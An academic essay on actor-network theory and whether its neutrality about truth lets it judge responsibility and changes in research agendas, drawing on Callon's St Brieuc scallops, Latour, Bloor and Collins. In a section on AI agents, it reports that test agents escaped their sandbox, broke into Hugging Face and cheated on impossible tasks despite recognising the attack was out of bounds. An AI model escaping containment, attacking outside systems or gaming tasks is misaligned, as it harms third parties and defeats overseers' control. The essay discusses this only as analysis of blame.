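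The rest of their answer concerns a man they call Andrew, the director of a large British laboratory. Andrew gathers information, travels to London and Brussels, and makes plans. Callon and Law ask what would happen if he lost his telephones, fax machine, secretary, computer and trains, and if his staff began to treat him as a porter. He could no longer plan anything. They then give him everything back and describe a crisis meeting. Andrew sees from a table of the working time booked to each project that the laboratory's most important project is short of staff and will probably fall behind. He can step in early only because scientists fill in time slips and administrators check and code them. Callon and Law conclude that the capacity for strategy is an effect of the whole arrangement and does not belong to Andrew alone.

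This is persuasive about capacity, but it seems to increase Andrew's responsibility. The forms that let him act also prevent him from claiming ignorance. If he reads the figures and does nothing, his superiors would be right to question him before questioning the clerk who coded the slips. A description of the network shows where information arrived and who could act on it. A fair inquiry into blame has to establish both, and must also establish what Andrew's job required of him.

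Some collectives have nobody in Andrew's position. Callon and Law cite the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's studies of high-energy physics, where nobody can separate the scientists' contributions from those of the particle detectors. The team may even choose someone who played no part in an experiment to present its results. Callon and Law describe responsibility as "being eroded" in such science, and they think the physicists have moved beyond the individual while sociologists lag behind. But a team can answer for its work collectively by withdrawing a result, explaining the error and changing its procedures, and we often expect the same of companies and governments. The worrying case is when nobody will speak for the team after something goes wrong.

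Defenders can also say, as Latour and Callon did in 1992, that symmetry is only a way of describing events. If so, it implies nothing about blame. Even *What has become of critique?*, a defence of critical sociology against Latour, accepts that a symmetrical method neither makes people and objects the same nor requires us to treat them the same way.

So the rule is harmless as long as the description includes what readers need to judge who is responsible and who loses. Callon's description mostly does, because he records both the delegates' agreement and the raid. An analyst who wrote only that certain actants had dissented would have followed the rule just as well, but left out what readers need for that judgment.

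### Allergic to onions

Susan Leigh Star, an American sociologist, was concerned about people whom an account of a network leaves out. Her 1991 essay *Power, Technology and the Phenomenology of Conventions* describes ordering at McDonald's with an onion allergy. She had to wait a long time for a hamburger without onions, because the kitchen was fast only at the standard order, so she found it easier to take the standard burger and scrape the onions off. She observed that McDonald's seems to serve everybody, except people who are vegetarian, keep kosher, need a salt-free diet or cannot afford to eat out. A network may run smoothly for most people because others do extra work to fit in, or go without.

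Star thought actor-network studies tended to miss this because they followed managers and heroes such as Pasteur. Anyone reading the sales figures would count her as a satisfied customer, since nobody at McDonald's records the scraping. Similarly, a researcher who cares about an unfashionable problem may keep her funding by describing her work in the terms her funder prefers, and work on the problem itself at weekends. She would look like a willing ally on a list of grants, and nobody would learn what she loses through the alliance without asking her.

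Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, made a broader complaint in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He argued that sociologists of technology explained a design by the groups that had fought over it, and so left out groups that had no say but would live with the result. He also thought they took little interest in how a technology later affected people and avoided judging whether it was good.

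Callon and Law's later discussion of Winner's most famous example partly supports him. Winner wrote in 1980 that Robert Moses, the New York planner, made the bridges over the parkway to Jones Beach too low for buses in order to keep black people out of the park. Callon and Law call the story "certainly alarming" and then use it to make a point about identity. In their account, there was at first only Moses and an indeterminate population. By the time the parkway was built, there was also a fairly stable group of people who could not get to the beach, and the bridges, buses and cars had helped create it as much as Moses had. The group later shrank as more people could afford cars.

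So actor-network theorists can notice an excluded group, but this one appears as a product of engineering, whose members have no apparent wish to go swimming. Callon and Law are more helpful about blame when they compare the bridges with other ways of excluding people. They suggest that billboards forbidding poor black people to use the road might have worked with enough policing, and that the bridges might have failed if someone had built low buses. To judge Moses, or the people who could have thwarted him, we need to know what else they could have done.

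The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story about the bridges, arguing in part that the authorities already kept buses off the parkways. If so, the bridges excluded hardly anyone the rules hadn't already excluded, and we should look for whoever made the rules.

In *Is Actor Network Theory Critique?* (2008), Andrea Whittle and André Spicer asked whether the theory could support a critical study of organisations. They expected such a study to show that seemingly natural arrangements could be different, to examine its own assumptions, and to question an organisation's goals instead of helping it reach them. They thought the theory fell short on all three, but was still useful for describing how people organise.

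The claim that actor-network theory makes arrangements look natural seems overstated. One of Callon and Law's examples is an electric car promoted by EDF, the French electricity utility, which announced in 1970 that the petrol engine was finished. The project began to fall apart after only a few weeks, so readers are unlikely to see it as natural. The complaint about goals is harder to answer, because an analyst who follows EDF will learn a great deal about what kept the car from succeeding but much less about whether towns and drivers should have wanted it.

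*What has become of critique?* makes a similar objection about power. Latour holds that "power" summarises the result of many people's actions and so cannot explain it. The paper accepts that calling an institution powerful tells us little about how it gets its way, and that sociologists should find out. But it argues that bodies such as the European Central Bank and Facebook have properties of their own, which any convincing account of the world must acknowledge. Similarly, a researcher who finds that women are paid less and suffer more sexual violence can reasonably call the pattern patriarchy without believing in a hidden entity of that name.

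The paper also identifies a double standard in Latour and Callon that is hard to defend for anyone who believes in symmetry. Latour faults critical sociologists for imposing their categories on the world, but Callon asks sociologists not to denounce economists for their simplified models, and to study how economists help create markets.

Its broader conclusion, that the approach is ill-suited to examining the powerful, goes further than its evidence allows. The paper itself cites Eyal Weizman's work on the architecture of the Israeli occupation and Timothy Mitchell's on colonialism and fossil fuels as accomplished studies that partly follow Latour's approach. Both authors trace how people build domination out of particular things and places, and both criticise it openly.

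### Starting from somewhere else

These studies support the usual reply to the power objection, that an analyst can start anywhere in a network and follow the links from there. Latour offers a good question for doing this. When someone mentions a "system" or an "empire", he asks in which building and which bureau we can find it, which is often what people who have lost something to an empire want to know too.

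Suppose we retold the St Brieuc case from the point of view of a skipper who could no longer fish in the bay because others had won privileges there. We would look for the office that granted the privileges, the rule it applied, and the people who had argued for the rule. We might learn that the skipper sold his boat, or that he switched to another catch and did well. This would fill a gap in Callon's account using his own methods, so the theory can deal with losers.

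But the theory doesn't provide everything the retelling needs. An analyst first has to suspect that the skipper exists, and then find evidence of him. A man who never attended a meeting might leave no trace in the documents and interviews that Callon used, so the analyst would have to search elsewhere, perhaps in old crew lists or letters of complaint.

Somebody also has to decide that the skipper matters. The starfish lost by the project too, and symmetry gives us no reason to retell the story for him rather than for them. Most of us would choose him without hesitation because we already think his losses matter more. Even after tracing his loss, we still wouldn't know whether anybody had wronged him. If too many boats were ruining the stock, some had to stay in port. He could fairly ask why his was one of them, and whether anyone helped him afterwards.

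In *Ethics in Actor Networks*, Katinka Waelbers and Philipp Dorstewitz (2014) set out what ethics would need from actor-network theory. They value Latour's approach because it takes in a range of technical, environmental and social factors. But they object that it describes people and things alike from the outside, in behaviourist terms, which leaves no proper place for the intelligence, sympathy and reflection that go into a responsible choice.

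They turn to Charles Darwin and the American philosopher John Dewey for these. Darwin traced the moral sense to social instincts combined with the ability to look back on one's actions, and so to regret having hurt somebody. Dewey treated deliberation as an imagined rehearsal of where different courses of action would lead. As we rehearse, we may revise our aims as well as our methods.

Dewey's approach suits translation, which changes people's aims, because he allows that a changed aim may be a better one. In a research field, it would mean asking people how they came to drop a problem. One researcher might say that she had compared two lines of work, thought about who would bear the risks of each, and changed her mind. Another might never have noticed that her aim had changed. If both moved to the same laboratory in the same year and wrote similar papers, their translations would look identical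 from outside. Reflection does not guarantee a good decision, and people are skilled at finding reasons for doing what benefits them. But we would need to hear a researcher's reasons to tell whether the laboratory had persuaded her or worn her down.

### Artifacts that plan

Asking participants for their reasons is straightforward when it is clear which of them could have any, and the scallops clearly could not. It is harder to tell with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, because they make plans, exchange messages and often write out their reasoning as they go.

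In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) draws on actor-network theory to argue that criminologists should stop seeing AI systems only as tools. He argues that when several agents interact, the whole network may produce harm that no person intended or programmed. His examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market that learned by themselves to maintain collusive prices, and trading algorithms whose interactions contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" of the American stock market.

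Campedelli describes a standard view that agency requires beliefs and desires, so AI systems have no agency. He prefers to judge agency by how far a system interacts, acts independently and adapts, which makes it a matter of degree and does not require consciousness. He also warns of a "liability gap", in which it becomes hard to trace blame for a harmful act to a user, owner or programmer.

Symmetry helps explain how such harm arises, because it discourages investigators from assuming that a human planned it. But if they stop there, it may widen the liability gap, since an outcome attributed to a whole network can easily seem to be nobody's fault. In the petrol case, that would obscure the fact that the sellers chose to let algorithms set their prices and kept the money.

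An incident in July 2026 showed how investigators might divide responsibility in practice. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking skills when AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames the agents' misaligned behaviour, the company's failure to extend its product safeguards to all internal tests, and a weak response to early warnings. OpenAI's technical report adds that on-call staff had looked into an alert in June and advised that the test did not need to stop. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' conduct with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had joined the attack despite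 recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, and that many had started looking for ways to cheat after receiving tasks that the test's developers had unintentionally made impossible. But OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside METR's scope, so readers had to rely mainly on OpenAI for an account of the company's role. Patel's *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) referred to "secret AI civilizations", and Olson's *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objected that such language distracts from OpenAI's human failures.

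An agent that describes an action as out of bounds and then takes it has done something no larva could do, and calling both dissidents would leave out the most alarming part. But this doesn't mean we can hold the agent responsible as we would a fisherman. We can retrain it, confine it or switch it off, but we do these things to prevent a repetition, and its written reasoning may be a poor guide to what produced its behaviour. A company can explain itself, compensate a victim and commit itself to new rules. Its duty doesn't shrink when the machine has more agency, because a firm that knows its systems can plan has more reason to watch them.

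The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes. An investigator could trace the misbehaviour from an agent's message to a training run, and then to the person who approved the run, much as Latour would recommend. To find out what duties that person had, and to whom, the investigator would have to consult laws, contracts and the company's public promises.

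## Can a theory that is neutral about truth tell improvement from corruption?

A company can keep every promise it has made to a research field and still leave the field's agenda worse. Suppose it persuades researchers, openly and politely, to stop studying a danger that later turns out to be real. Nobody has broken a duty, but the change is a corruption, because researchers made it to suit an ally and it left the field worse at preventing harm. If the danger was never real, the same change may have been an improvement, since it freed people to work on something else. The verdict therefore depends on whether the danger was real, and an analyst who follows Callon's rule of agnosticism must not take sides on that question.

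### What neutrality is good for

Neutrality makes most sense for someone watching an unsettled dispute. *Science in Action* (Latour, 1987) starts in Paris in 1985, where a visiting programmer at the Institut Pasteur calls up a picture of the DNA double helix and has no reason to question its shape. The book then goes back to Cambridge in the early 1950s, when James Watson and Francis Crick had twice wrongly announced that they had worked out the structure. Rosalind Franklin thought the molecule might have three strands, and the head of the laboratory wanted Watson and Crick to give up. Then Linus Pauling, a leading chemist, produced a three-strand model that should have fallen apart under the ordinary rules of chemistry. Watson and Crick had to ask whether Pauling had made a basic mistake or had changed the rules.

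People in that position can't settle the question by pointing out that DNA is a double helix, because that is what they are trying to find out. A historian can point it out, but DNA had the same shape in 1951 as in 1953, so its shape alone can't explain why scientists accepted a double helix in 1953 and not before. Part of the explanation is that Watson shared an office with Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer, who told him that the textbooks drew some of the bases of DNA in the wrong chemical form. When we call the accepted model "true", we endorse it without explaining how anyone came to accept it.

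The same goes for calling a machine "efficient". The computer in the Paris office was a Data General Eclipse. In 1980 it was a mess of chips and cables that dozens of engineers could barely keep running for a few seconds. Saying that it sold because it was efficient means that it eventually did well by some measure, but leaves out how the engineers got it to work and who chose the measure. At the time, the team's leader wasn't sure whether to believe the marketing experts, who said customers wanted to keep using their old software.

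Latour made this into a rule of method, which Bouterse quotes. The settlement of a controversy is the cause of "Nature's representation", so we can never use "this consequence, Nature" to explain why people settled it. A companion rule forbids explaining the settlement by society, for the same reason. Gieryn, in *An Adept and Amusing Analysis of Science*, describes how Latour illustrated the idea with a drawing of Janus, the two-faced Roman god. The old face calls nature the cause that ended the controversy, and the young face calls it the consequence.

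Bouterse points out that the rule shifts from nature's representation to nature itself. The settlement of 1953 produced the textbook picture of DNA, but the molecule may still have helped produce the settlement. Bouterse explains that Latour made this shift deliberately, because he believed that the history of science produces nature itself as well as our picture of it. We can accept a weaker form of the rule, as a warning against describing an unsettled dispute as if its outcome were already known. Historians who follow this form can still say afterwards who was right. Under Latour's stronger form they can't, because it removes the independent fact they would need to judge by.

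### Bloor's symmetry and Callon's extension

Callon started from David Bloor's symmetry principle, which holds that the same kinds of cause must explain true and false beliefs. That principle requires only the weaker form. Kochan notes in *Finitude, Humility, and the Bloor-Latour Debate* that it also covers rational and irrational beliefs, and successful and unsuccessful ones.

Collins illustrates the principle with the Catholic mass. Many people in the south of Ireland believe the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, and many in the north believe the bread and wine only represent the body and blood. A sociologist explains both beliefs by how people grew up, which leaves open who is right. Collins, who doesn't believe the bread changes, says his own upbringing largely explains his disbelief. A lopsided account would say that the northerners believe what they do because of their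 upbringing, and that the southerners believe what they do because the bread really does change and they can tell. Collins thinks such accounts are risky, because the analyst has to know who is right and may be relying on the analyst's own upbringing without noticing.

Bloor's sociologist explains differences of belief by social causes and assumes that scientists are responding to a natural world that exists independently of them. He doesn't adopt Callon's agnosticism about society or Callon's single vocabulary for people and things.

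The disagreement peaked in 1999 with Bloor's article *Anti-Latour*. According to Kochan, Latour had attacked first, seven years earlier, claiming that Bloor's symmetry took all explanatory power from nature and gave it to society. Bloor answered that nature helps to cause beliefs but never determines them by itself, citing Millikan and Ehrenhaft's quarrel over electrons. In his reply, *For Bloor and Beyond* (1998), written before both pieces appeared, Latour acknowledged a debt to Bloor but called his definition of the social world impossible. He also asked how an object can play a role if it makes no difference. Bloor said that Latour had "confused different 'differences'", since electrons made a difference to what each man believed but did not explain why Millikan and Ehrenhaft disagreed.

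Bloor had the better argument in that exchange. But he was comparing two beliefs about the same world. To judge an agenda, we have to ask how the same change would have turned out if the world had been different.

### Two fields with the same history

Imagine two research fields whose founders warn that some future technology could get out of control and cause serious harm, which they want to prevent. Both win the support of companies that would prefer them to work on faults that already injure a few people each year. Over ten years, the same number of researchers in each field move to working on those faults, and they leave behind the same minutes, grant applications and emails. The danger was real in one field, but in the other the founders had misunderstood the technology, which could never have got out of control. Nobody has yet built a system advanced enough to show which founders were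 right.

The objection to actor-network theory then goes like this:

1. A network description of a field records what its members and allies said and did, and how things behaved in their dealings with them, up to a given date.
2. The two fields match in all these respects, so they have the same description.
3. They also have the same baseline, which is to prevent serious harm.
4. Against that baseline, the change was a corruption in the field where the danger was real, and an improvement in the field where it wasn't.
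5. So the description doesn't determine the verdict, even when we add the baseline.

A defender could deny that the fields would look alike, because actor-network theory includes things as well as people, and a real danger should have noticeable effects sooner or later. But if the danger depends on machines nobody has built, it may not yet affect how anyone deals with the machines that exist.

On Latour's stronger position, the two cases don't differ. If nature is the result of settling controversies, there is no fact yet about the danger in either field. Bouterse quotes him rejecting the "good-sense conception" in which human history unfolds inside a natural world that has no history of its own. Latour did let later settlements rewrite the past. He held that after 1864 airborne germs had been there all along, though before Pasteur's work they had not. If the same holds for dangers, a field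 could turn a corruption into an improvement by convincing everyone that there had never been anything to fear. But most of us think people can be in danger even when they all agree that they are safe.

The argument also proves less against the theory than it seems to. An ordinary historian with the same minutes and emails couldn't tell the two fields apart either, because the evidence is the same in both. But the historian can then ask engineers whether the danger is plausible, weigh their answer, and put the conclusion into the account, while an analyst who follows Callon has to report that answer as one more position in the dispute.

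The argument also doesn't show that anyone behaved unreasonably. Researchers in both fields had the same evidence, so if leaving the old problem was a sensible bet in one field, it was a sensible bet in the other. We could judge fields by their bets rather than their outcomes, which would be fairer to people who can't see the future. But somebody would still have to judge how good the evidence was, and the rule of agnosticism doesn't allow the analyst to do that either.

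### Persuasion and force

Olga Amsterdamska, a sociologist of science, reviewed *Science in Action* in 1990 in *Surely You Are Joking, Monsieur Latour!* She argued that a theory describing science through allies and trials of strength cannot distinguish persuasion from force.

Monteiro and Hanseth are sympathetic to actor-network theory, but their summary of it in *Social shaping of information infrastructure* (2018) shows what she was worried about. They explain that in the theory, acceptance, "truth" or stability results when enough interests line up. In an example they take from Latour, hotel managers want guests to leave their keys at the front desk. A sign didn't work, and neither did a doorkeeper, so the managers attached the keys to metal knobs and made the knobs heavier until guests handed them in. For the managers, the knob is a stronger way than the sign of getting the same result.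 But the knob worked by making the key a nuisance to keep, rather than by asking guests to cooperate, so the returned keys don't show that guests had come to agree with the managers.

This matters more when a research field changes direction. Suppose twenty researchers stop working on a problem, ten because an experiment convinced them it was unimportant and ten because their grants ran out. The first ten would probably have stayed if the experiment had gone the other way, so their leaving is evidence about the problem. The other ten would have left whether or not the problem was important. An analyst who records all twenty as enrolled by the same ally loses one of the best clues to whether the change was an improvement.

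The historian Schuster (1989) called Latour's approach tautological and Whiggish. Whig history tells the past as a march towards the present. The criticism is fair if the only evidence that one side had the stronger network is that it won. Latour would then be breaking his own rule against explaining a dispute by its outcome, because he would be using "strong" just as the histories he criticised used "true".

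A 1994 article in Lingua Franca quotes a cruder criticism from the biologist Paul Gross and the mathematician Norman Levitt, who said that Latour depicts science as a brawl won by whoever gathers "the biggest and nastiest gang of henchmen". That is unfair to his account of DNA. In it, readers can see that the head of the laboratory gave Watson and Crick an order, while Donohue gave Watson a reason, about hydrogen bonds, that left him "thoroughly worried" about his model. But Latour gives readers no way to rank the two.

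Latour knew about this worry. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he describes a psychologist at a meeting in Brazil asking him whether he believed in reality. Latour laughed and said of course. He traced the question partly to an old fear that force will take over if reason doesn't rule. He answered that science studies had added realism to the picture of science by showing scientists at work with their instruments and know-how. He wrote that we can be relatively sure of many things because laboratory practice gives us so many connections to them. This is a reasonable answer to the psychologist but not to Amsterdamska, because a calibrated instrument and a threatening funder are both connections, and only the instrument should make us surer.

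### Neutral studies with partisan effects

Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin raised a more practical problem in *Captives of Controversy* (1990). They had studied live disputes, including those over fluoride in drinking water and vitamin C as a cancer treatment, and found that the participants wouldn't let them stay neutral. They argued that a symmetrical study usually helps whichever side has less scientific authority. If most experts dismiss a claim, a study that explains both sides by the same social causes makes the claim look more respectable. Collins replied by defending neutrality as a method.

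The philosopher Hans Radder argued in 1992 that studies of this kind, including actor-network studies, could not avoid normative questions and should address them openly. Amsterdamska and Hagendijk had already complained in *De nieuwe zekerheden van het hedendaags wetenschapsonderzoek* (1990) that nobody was thinking systematically about what science studies meant for public debate, even though the field encouraged scepticism about the value of scientific knowledge.

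None of this makes a symmetrical study false, and sometimes the side with less authority deserves the help. Suppose a sociologist wrote an even-handed history of a quarrel between a field's founders and the companies that later hired most of its researchers. If the founders had become marginal, the history would probably make people take them more seriously. That would be useful if the founders were right about the danger, but it would give them undeserved credit if they were wrong. The sociologist could not say which she had done without giving up the neutrality she had claimed.

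### When things resist

Defenders of the theory can answer much of this well by arguing that things resist. In the scallop programme, the larvae stopped anchoring and the researchers' colleagues began to doubt, so no sociologist had to declare that the programme was in trouble. Latour later wrote an essay about things that "strike back". On this view, an analyst can stay neutral because bad translations eventually fail without the analyst's help.

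This often works well. Watson expected other chemists to find Pauling's mistake within days of publication, and thought that he and Crick had at most six weeks before Pauling was back in the race. The error hurt Pauling's pride a little, but it left DNA unchanged for the next attempt. At St Brieuc, the researchers could hang out new collectors the following year. If our two imaginary fields could test their danger as often and with as little harm, they would soon stop looking alike.

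Resistance is less help with a problem that people have stopped studying. Larvae can fail to anchor only where somebody has hung a net. When researchers drop a question, they also stop running the trials that might have shown they were wrong to drop it, so a decade without resistance may only mean that nobody was looking.

The reply fails altogether when the first serious error may be irreversible. If people lost control of AI systems and could not regain it, the failure would show that an agenda had been wrong, but perhaps nobody could act on that knowledge. Actor-network theory uses the word "irreversible" differently. As Monteiro and Hanseth explain, Callon calls a translation irreversible to the extent that people can't return to when it was one option among several, and that it shapes later translations. The design of a country's electrical sockets is irreversible in this sense, though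 it may be excellent.

We learn little about a danger like that by waiting. Suppose the danger, if real, has a one in a hundred chance of striking in any given year and gives no warning. The chance of ten quiet years is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if the danger isn't real. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should, after ten quiet years, still put the probability that the danger is real at 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 1), or about 47 per cent. The two fields would be almost as hard to tell apart as they were at the start, although one had run a roughly one in ten risk of disaster.

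The assumption that there would be no warning is harsh, because smaller failures often come first and people can learn from them while there is still time. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people survived the error, investigated it and learned something about how such agents behave. But how much we can learn from the incident about losing control of more capable systems depends on whether the same causes would operate in them. That is a technical question, and an analyst who won't take sides on such questions can only list other people's answers.

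Collins also allows for waiting. He concedes that an analyst could reasonably treat a scientific belief as true once nearly everyone competent agrees, although he doubts that we would learn much from doing so. Writing in 2014, he thought that gravitational-wave astronomy might be that uncontroversial in 30 or 40 years. He is scornful of philosophers who reject a claim while scientists are still working on it. A funder who has to decide this spring can't wait 40 years for agreement, though a historian can.

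### Experts before the facts are in

Collins and Robert Evans had taken up that difficulty in their 2002 paper on the "third wave" of science studies. They pointed out that politicians usually have to decide before scientists agree, so we need some way to tell whose advice is worth hearing before we know who is right. They proposed using expertise to decide, and distinguished two kinds. People with contributory expertise know enough to do the work, while people with interactional expertise can't do it but can discuss it competently with those who do.

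Collins tried this out on himself. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions, and nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

An outsider who wanted to assess a research agenda could aim for the same standard. Meeting it wouldn't be enough to tell our two imaginary fields apart, since experts would face the same evidence in both. But experts could judge whether the case for leaving the old problem was good, which nobody could learn from a record of who had joined whom. These experts would be harder to identify than experts on gravitational waves. The judges in Collins's test could check his answers against the established physics they shared, while researchers studying a danger that nobody has seen may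 disagree about what counts as a competent answer.

Collins and Evans added a moral argument, which they call elective modernism and develop in *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017). Scientists at their best say what would prove them wrong and listen to criticism whoever it comes from. Collins and Evans think that a society should choose to value these habits because they are good in themselves, without first proving that science arrives at the truth. Elected governments may still overrule scientific advice, but they shouldn't misrepresent it. Alternation lets Collins defend this position while remaining a relativist when he explains beliefs.

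Elective modernism lets us condemn some changes without knowing what the world is like. If a company persuaded researchers to hide failed tests, Collins and Evans could object equally in both of our imaginary fields. But researchers can publish every failed test, answer every critic and still spend ten years on the wrong problem. To judge whether they have, we need to know more than whether they followed scientific norms.

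### The quarrel over "post-truth"

In 2017 the journal *Social Studies of Science* published an exchange about whether this kind of neutrality had done harm outside universities. Brexit and the election of Donald Trump had started a debate about "post-truth" politics, in which facts seemed to count for little, and some people blamed scholars who had spent decades questioning the authority of science. The journal's editor, Sergio Sismondo, rejected the charge in an editorial, *Post-truth?* He argued that science studies had shown how much equipment, skill and organisation it takes to make knowledge, so no one who understood it would think a tweet was as good as a laboratory result.

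Collins, Evans and Martin Weinel disagreed, arguing in *STS as Science or Politics?* that symmetry, and the campaign to democratise science that grew out of it, do invite people to distrust experts, whatever the scholars had intended. They wanted the field to admit this and to explain what makes expertise valuable. Michael Lynch, an American sociologist of science, answered that symmetry is a policy for investigating disputes and has never implied that all claims are equally credible. Steve Fuller thought the field had helped bring about the post-truth condition and should stop being embarrassed about it, and he expanded this view into a book the following year. In *Experts and the Will of the People* (2019), written with Darrin Durant, Collins, Evans and Weinel continued their argument by defending scientific experts as a check on populist leaders.

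The claim that sociologists caused post-truth politics is weak, because voters had plenty of other reasons to distrust experts and few had probably read Bloor. Lynch's defence of symmetry is logically sound for the version Bloor and Collins practise, since they explain a belief without saying anything for or against it. The same defence is harder to make for Latour's stronger rule, because someone who holds that settling a controversy produces the facts has weaker grounds to object when a politician declares a controversy settled.

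Sismondo's own defence also has a gap, because creating doubt can take a great deal of work, just as making knowledge does. For decades American cigarette companies paid for research, consultants and institutes to keep the question of smoking and cancer open. An analyst who followed Callon's rules could describe that effort in useful detail. She could report that many doctors said smoking causes cancer, but not that they were right.

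## Have the theory's own authors supplied a way to judge?

Latour worried about manufactured doubt well before the quarrel over post-truth. In 2003 he read a New York Times editorial about Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist who thought his party was losing the scientific debate on global warming and wanted it to keep telling the public that the science was uncertain. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, Latour (2004) admitted that he too had spent years pointing out the uncertainty behind accepted facts, and he wondered whether he had been wrong to help invent science studies.

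Around this time, several people who had founded or extended actor-network theory proposed ways of telling good science and good politics from bad. Some of their standards concern the process, including who had a say and what had a chance to object, while others concern the result. When we call a change in an agenda a corruption or an improvement, we are judging a result, because we are saying how well the agenda now serves its baseline.

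### What Latour regretted

Latour admits to a mistake in his essay, though he writes that he isn't trying "to regret what I have done". He had believed that the only effective way to criticise a supposed fact was to turn away from it and study the conditions that produced it. On this view, someone who doubted a claim about melting ice would study the glaciologists' careers and funding rather than the ice.

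Latour thought this habit had become a trick that always works. Critics explain away whatever they dislike, such as other people's gods, as a projection of the believers' wishes. They then explain the believers' behaviour by causes they do trust, such as economic forces or genes, without asking how economists or geneticists established them. It troubled him that conspiracy theorists reason in a similar way, starting by disbelieving everyone and ending by blaming hidden powers. A neighbour in his village thought him naive for believing that terrorists had attacked the United States.

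Even so, Latour refused to defend science by appealing to plain facts, because he thought a plain fact leaves out most of what keeps a thing in existence. One of his examples is the space shuttle Columbia, which most people took for granted until it broke up over the United States in February 2003. Searchers then gathered the debris in a hall as evidence, and anyone could see how many techniques, institutions and controls had kept the shuttle flying. Latour calls a thing, considered together with everything that sustains it, a "matter of concern". He wanted critics to help assemble and protect such things instead of debunking them. A defender of climate science would presumably show people the thermometers, ice cores and arguments behind the conclusion, as well as telling them that it is true.

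This is good advice for answering Luntz, but it isn't yet a test. Latour comes closest to one when he remarks that a bare fact is something people have failed to assemble "according to due process". He adds that nobody should limit the participants in advance. By that standard, the agreement that scientists and delegates reached at Brest in 1974 was premature, because the fishermen who would have to leave the reserve unfished took no part in it. This is a verdict on the process, but the essay doesn't specify what due process requires, so the researchers couldn't have used the standard to decide whether one more meeting would be enough. Luntz could also have used it, since anyone who wants delay can ask for more participants.

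### Learning to smell

In *How to Talk About the Body*, Latour (2004) set out a more definite standard, which he credited to the Belgian philosophers Isabelle Stengers and Vinciane Despret. He introduced it with an example from the perfume trade. Trainees spend a week with a kit of fragrances that a teacher has arranged from the sharpest contrasts to the smallest. At first they can tell little more than sweet smells from foul ones, but by the end of the week they can pick out fine differences even when other odours mask them.

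Latour calls the trainees "articulate", meaning that different odours now make them respond differently. Chemists gain a similar ability from instruments that separate the ingredients of a mixture. In both cases, artificial equipment brings people into closer contact with the world. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether scientists have found something real or constructed it, because good construction is how they notice more of what is there.

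Stengers and Despret turn this into a test of good science, which Latour compares with Karl Popper's. Popper held that a scientific theory must run the risk of an experiment proving it false. Latour thinks scientists should risk more, because under Popper's test they still choose the question and the result can only be yes or no. Stengers and Despret also want scientists to design their work so that they can discover they were asking the wrong question. Afterwards we should compare what we can now say about what they studied and what it does with what we could say before. If there is no difference, the scientists have wasted the money, however rigorous they were.

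They think this is harder to achieve with people than with things. A chemist's hopes don't change how chemicals behave, but people tend to go along with scientists. Latour's example is an experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, in which volunteers gave another person what they believed were painful electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. Milgram took this as evidence about obedience in general, but Latour, following Stengers and Despret, says it showed only that people will obey a scientist. A researcher who studies people should therefore make it easy for them to object.

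At St Brieuc, the researchers pass this test with the larvae but not with the fishermen. They learned a good deal about what the larvae need by varying where and how they hung their collectors, even though their question, "does *Pecten maximus* anchor?", seems to allow only a yes or a no. The fishermen's delegates accepted the programme without discussion, the kind of agreement that Stengers and Despret distrust. The raid on the reserve might have led the researchers to ask how fishermen were supposed to live until the new stock matured, but nothing in Callon's account suggests that it did.

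This standard gives more guidance on how to do research than any other in the group. It also judges a result, by what the inquiry has taught us. But we can learn a great deal about something that hardly matters. Researchers who leave a grave danger to study small faults may well discover many new differences among the faults. They would score equally well in both of the imaginary fields that share a history, although the danger was real in only one.

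Latour gives a partial answer when he distinguishes good generalisations, which connect more things, from bad ones, which dismiss whatever they don't cover. He describes the philosopher Paul Churchland, who carried a scan of his wife's brain in his wallet as his picture of her. Latour has no objection if the scan adds to the ways we can know a person, but he objects when Churchland claims that brain scans will make our ordinary ways of recognising each other obsolete.

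Latour's rule would help us assess a change of agenda. Newcomers add to a field when they bring methods and leave its old question open. Latour would object if they eliminated that question by declaring it meaningless without having tested it. But scientists are sometimes right to eliminate a question. If the founders of a field had misunderstood the technology they feared, keeping their worry alive for the sake of variety would do no good. The rule protects us from dropping a question carelessly, but someone still has to know when to drop one.

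### A parliament with room for scallops

Latour's *Politics of Nature* (1999 in French, 2004 in English) describes the due process that his essay on critique only mentions. In a passage quoted in Philobiblon's *Notes from Bruno Latour Politics and Nature*, he proposes replacing the division between facts and values with two powers, one "to take into account" and the other "to put in order". He disliked the division because it lets scientists settle what exists before anyone else may discuss what matters.

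Each power involves two tasks, which Latour arranges in a sequence:

1. Perplexity is the task of noticing that something new may have to be reckoned with, before anyone has settled what it is.
2. Consultation is the task of finding out who can speak about it and hearing them.
3. Hierarchy is the task of ranking the newcomer against everything the community already cares about, which usually requires compromise.
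4. Institution is the task of closing the discussion, so that people can rely on the outcome.

*Composing the Cosmos with Bruno Latour* (History of Anthropology Review) describes this arrangement as a parliament with two houses, one for each power. Its members speak for things as well as people. In *Outline of a Parliament of Things*, Latour (2018) explains that all the spokespersons would meet in one place, whatever the origin of those they represent. A biologist speaking for larvae would sit beside a delegate speaking for fishermen, and others could question whether either represented anyone.

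The St Brieuc programme began well by these rules. The researchers were properly perplexed, since they allowed that the Breton scallop might behave differently from the Japanese one. They consulted colleagues and delegates but never reached most of the fishermen. In Callon's account, nobody openly weighed the present catch against the future stock, which is the task of hierarchy. The scientists then treated the claim about anchoring as established. Latour could say that they closed the discussion before finishing consultation and hierarchy, which should have come first.

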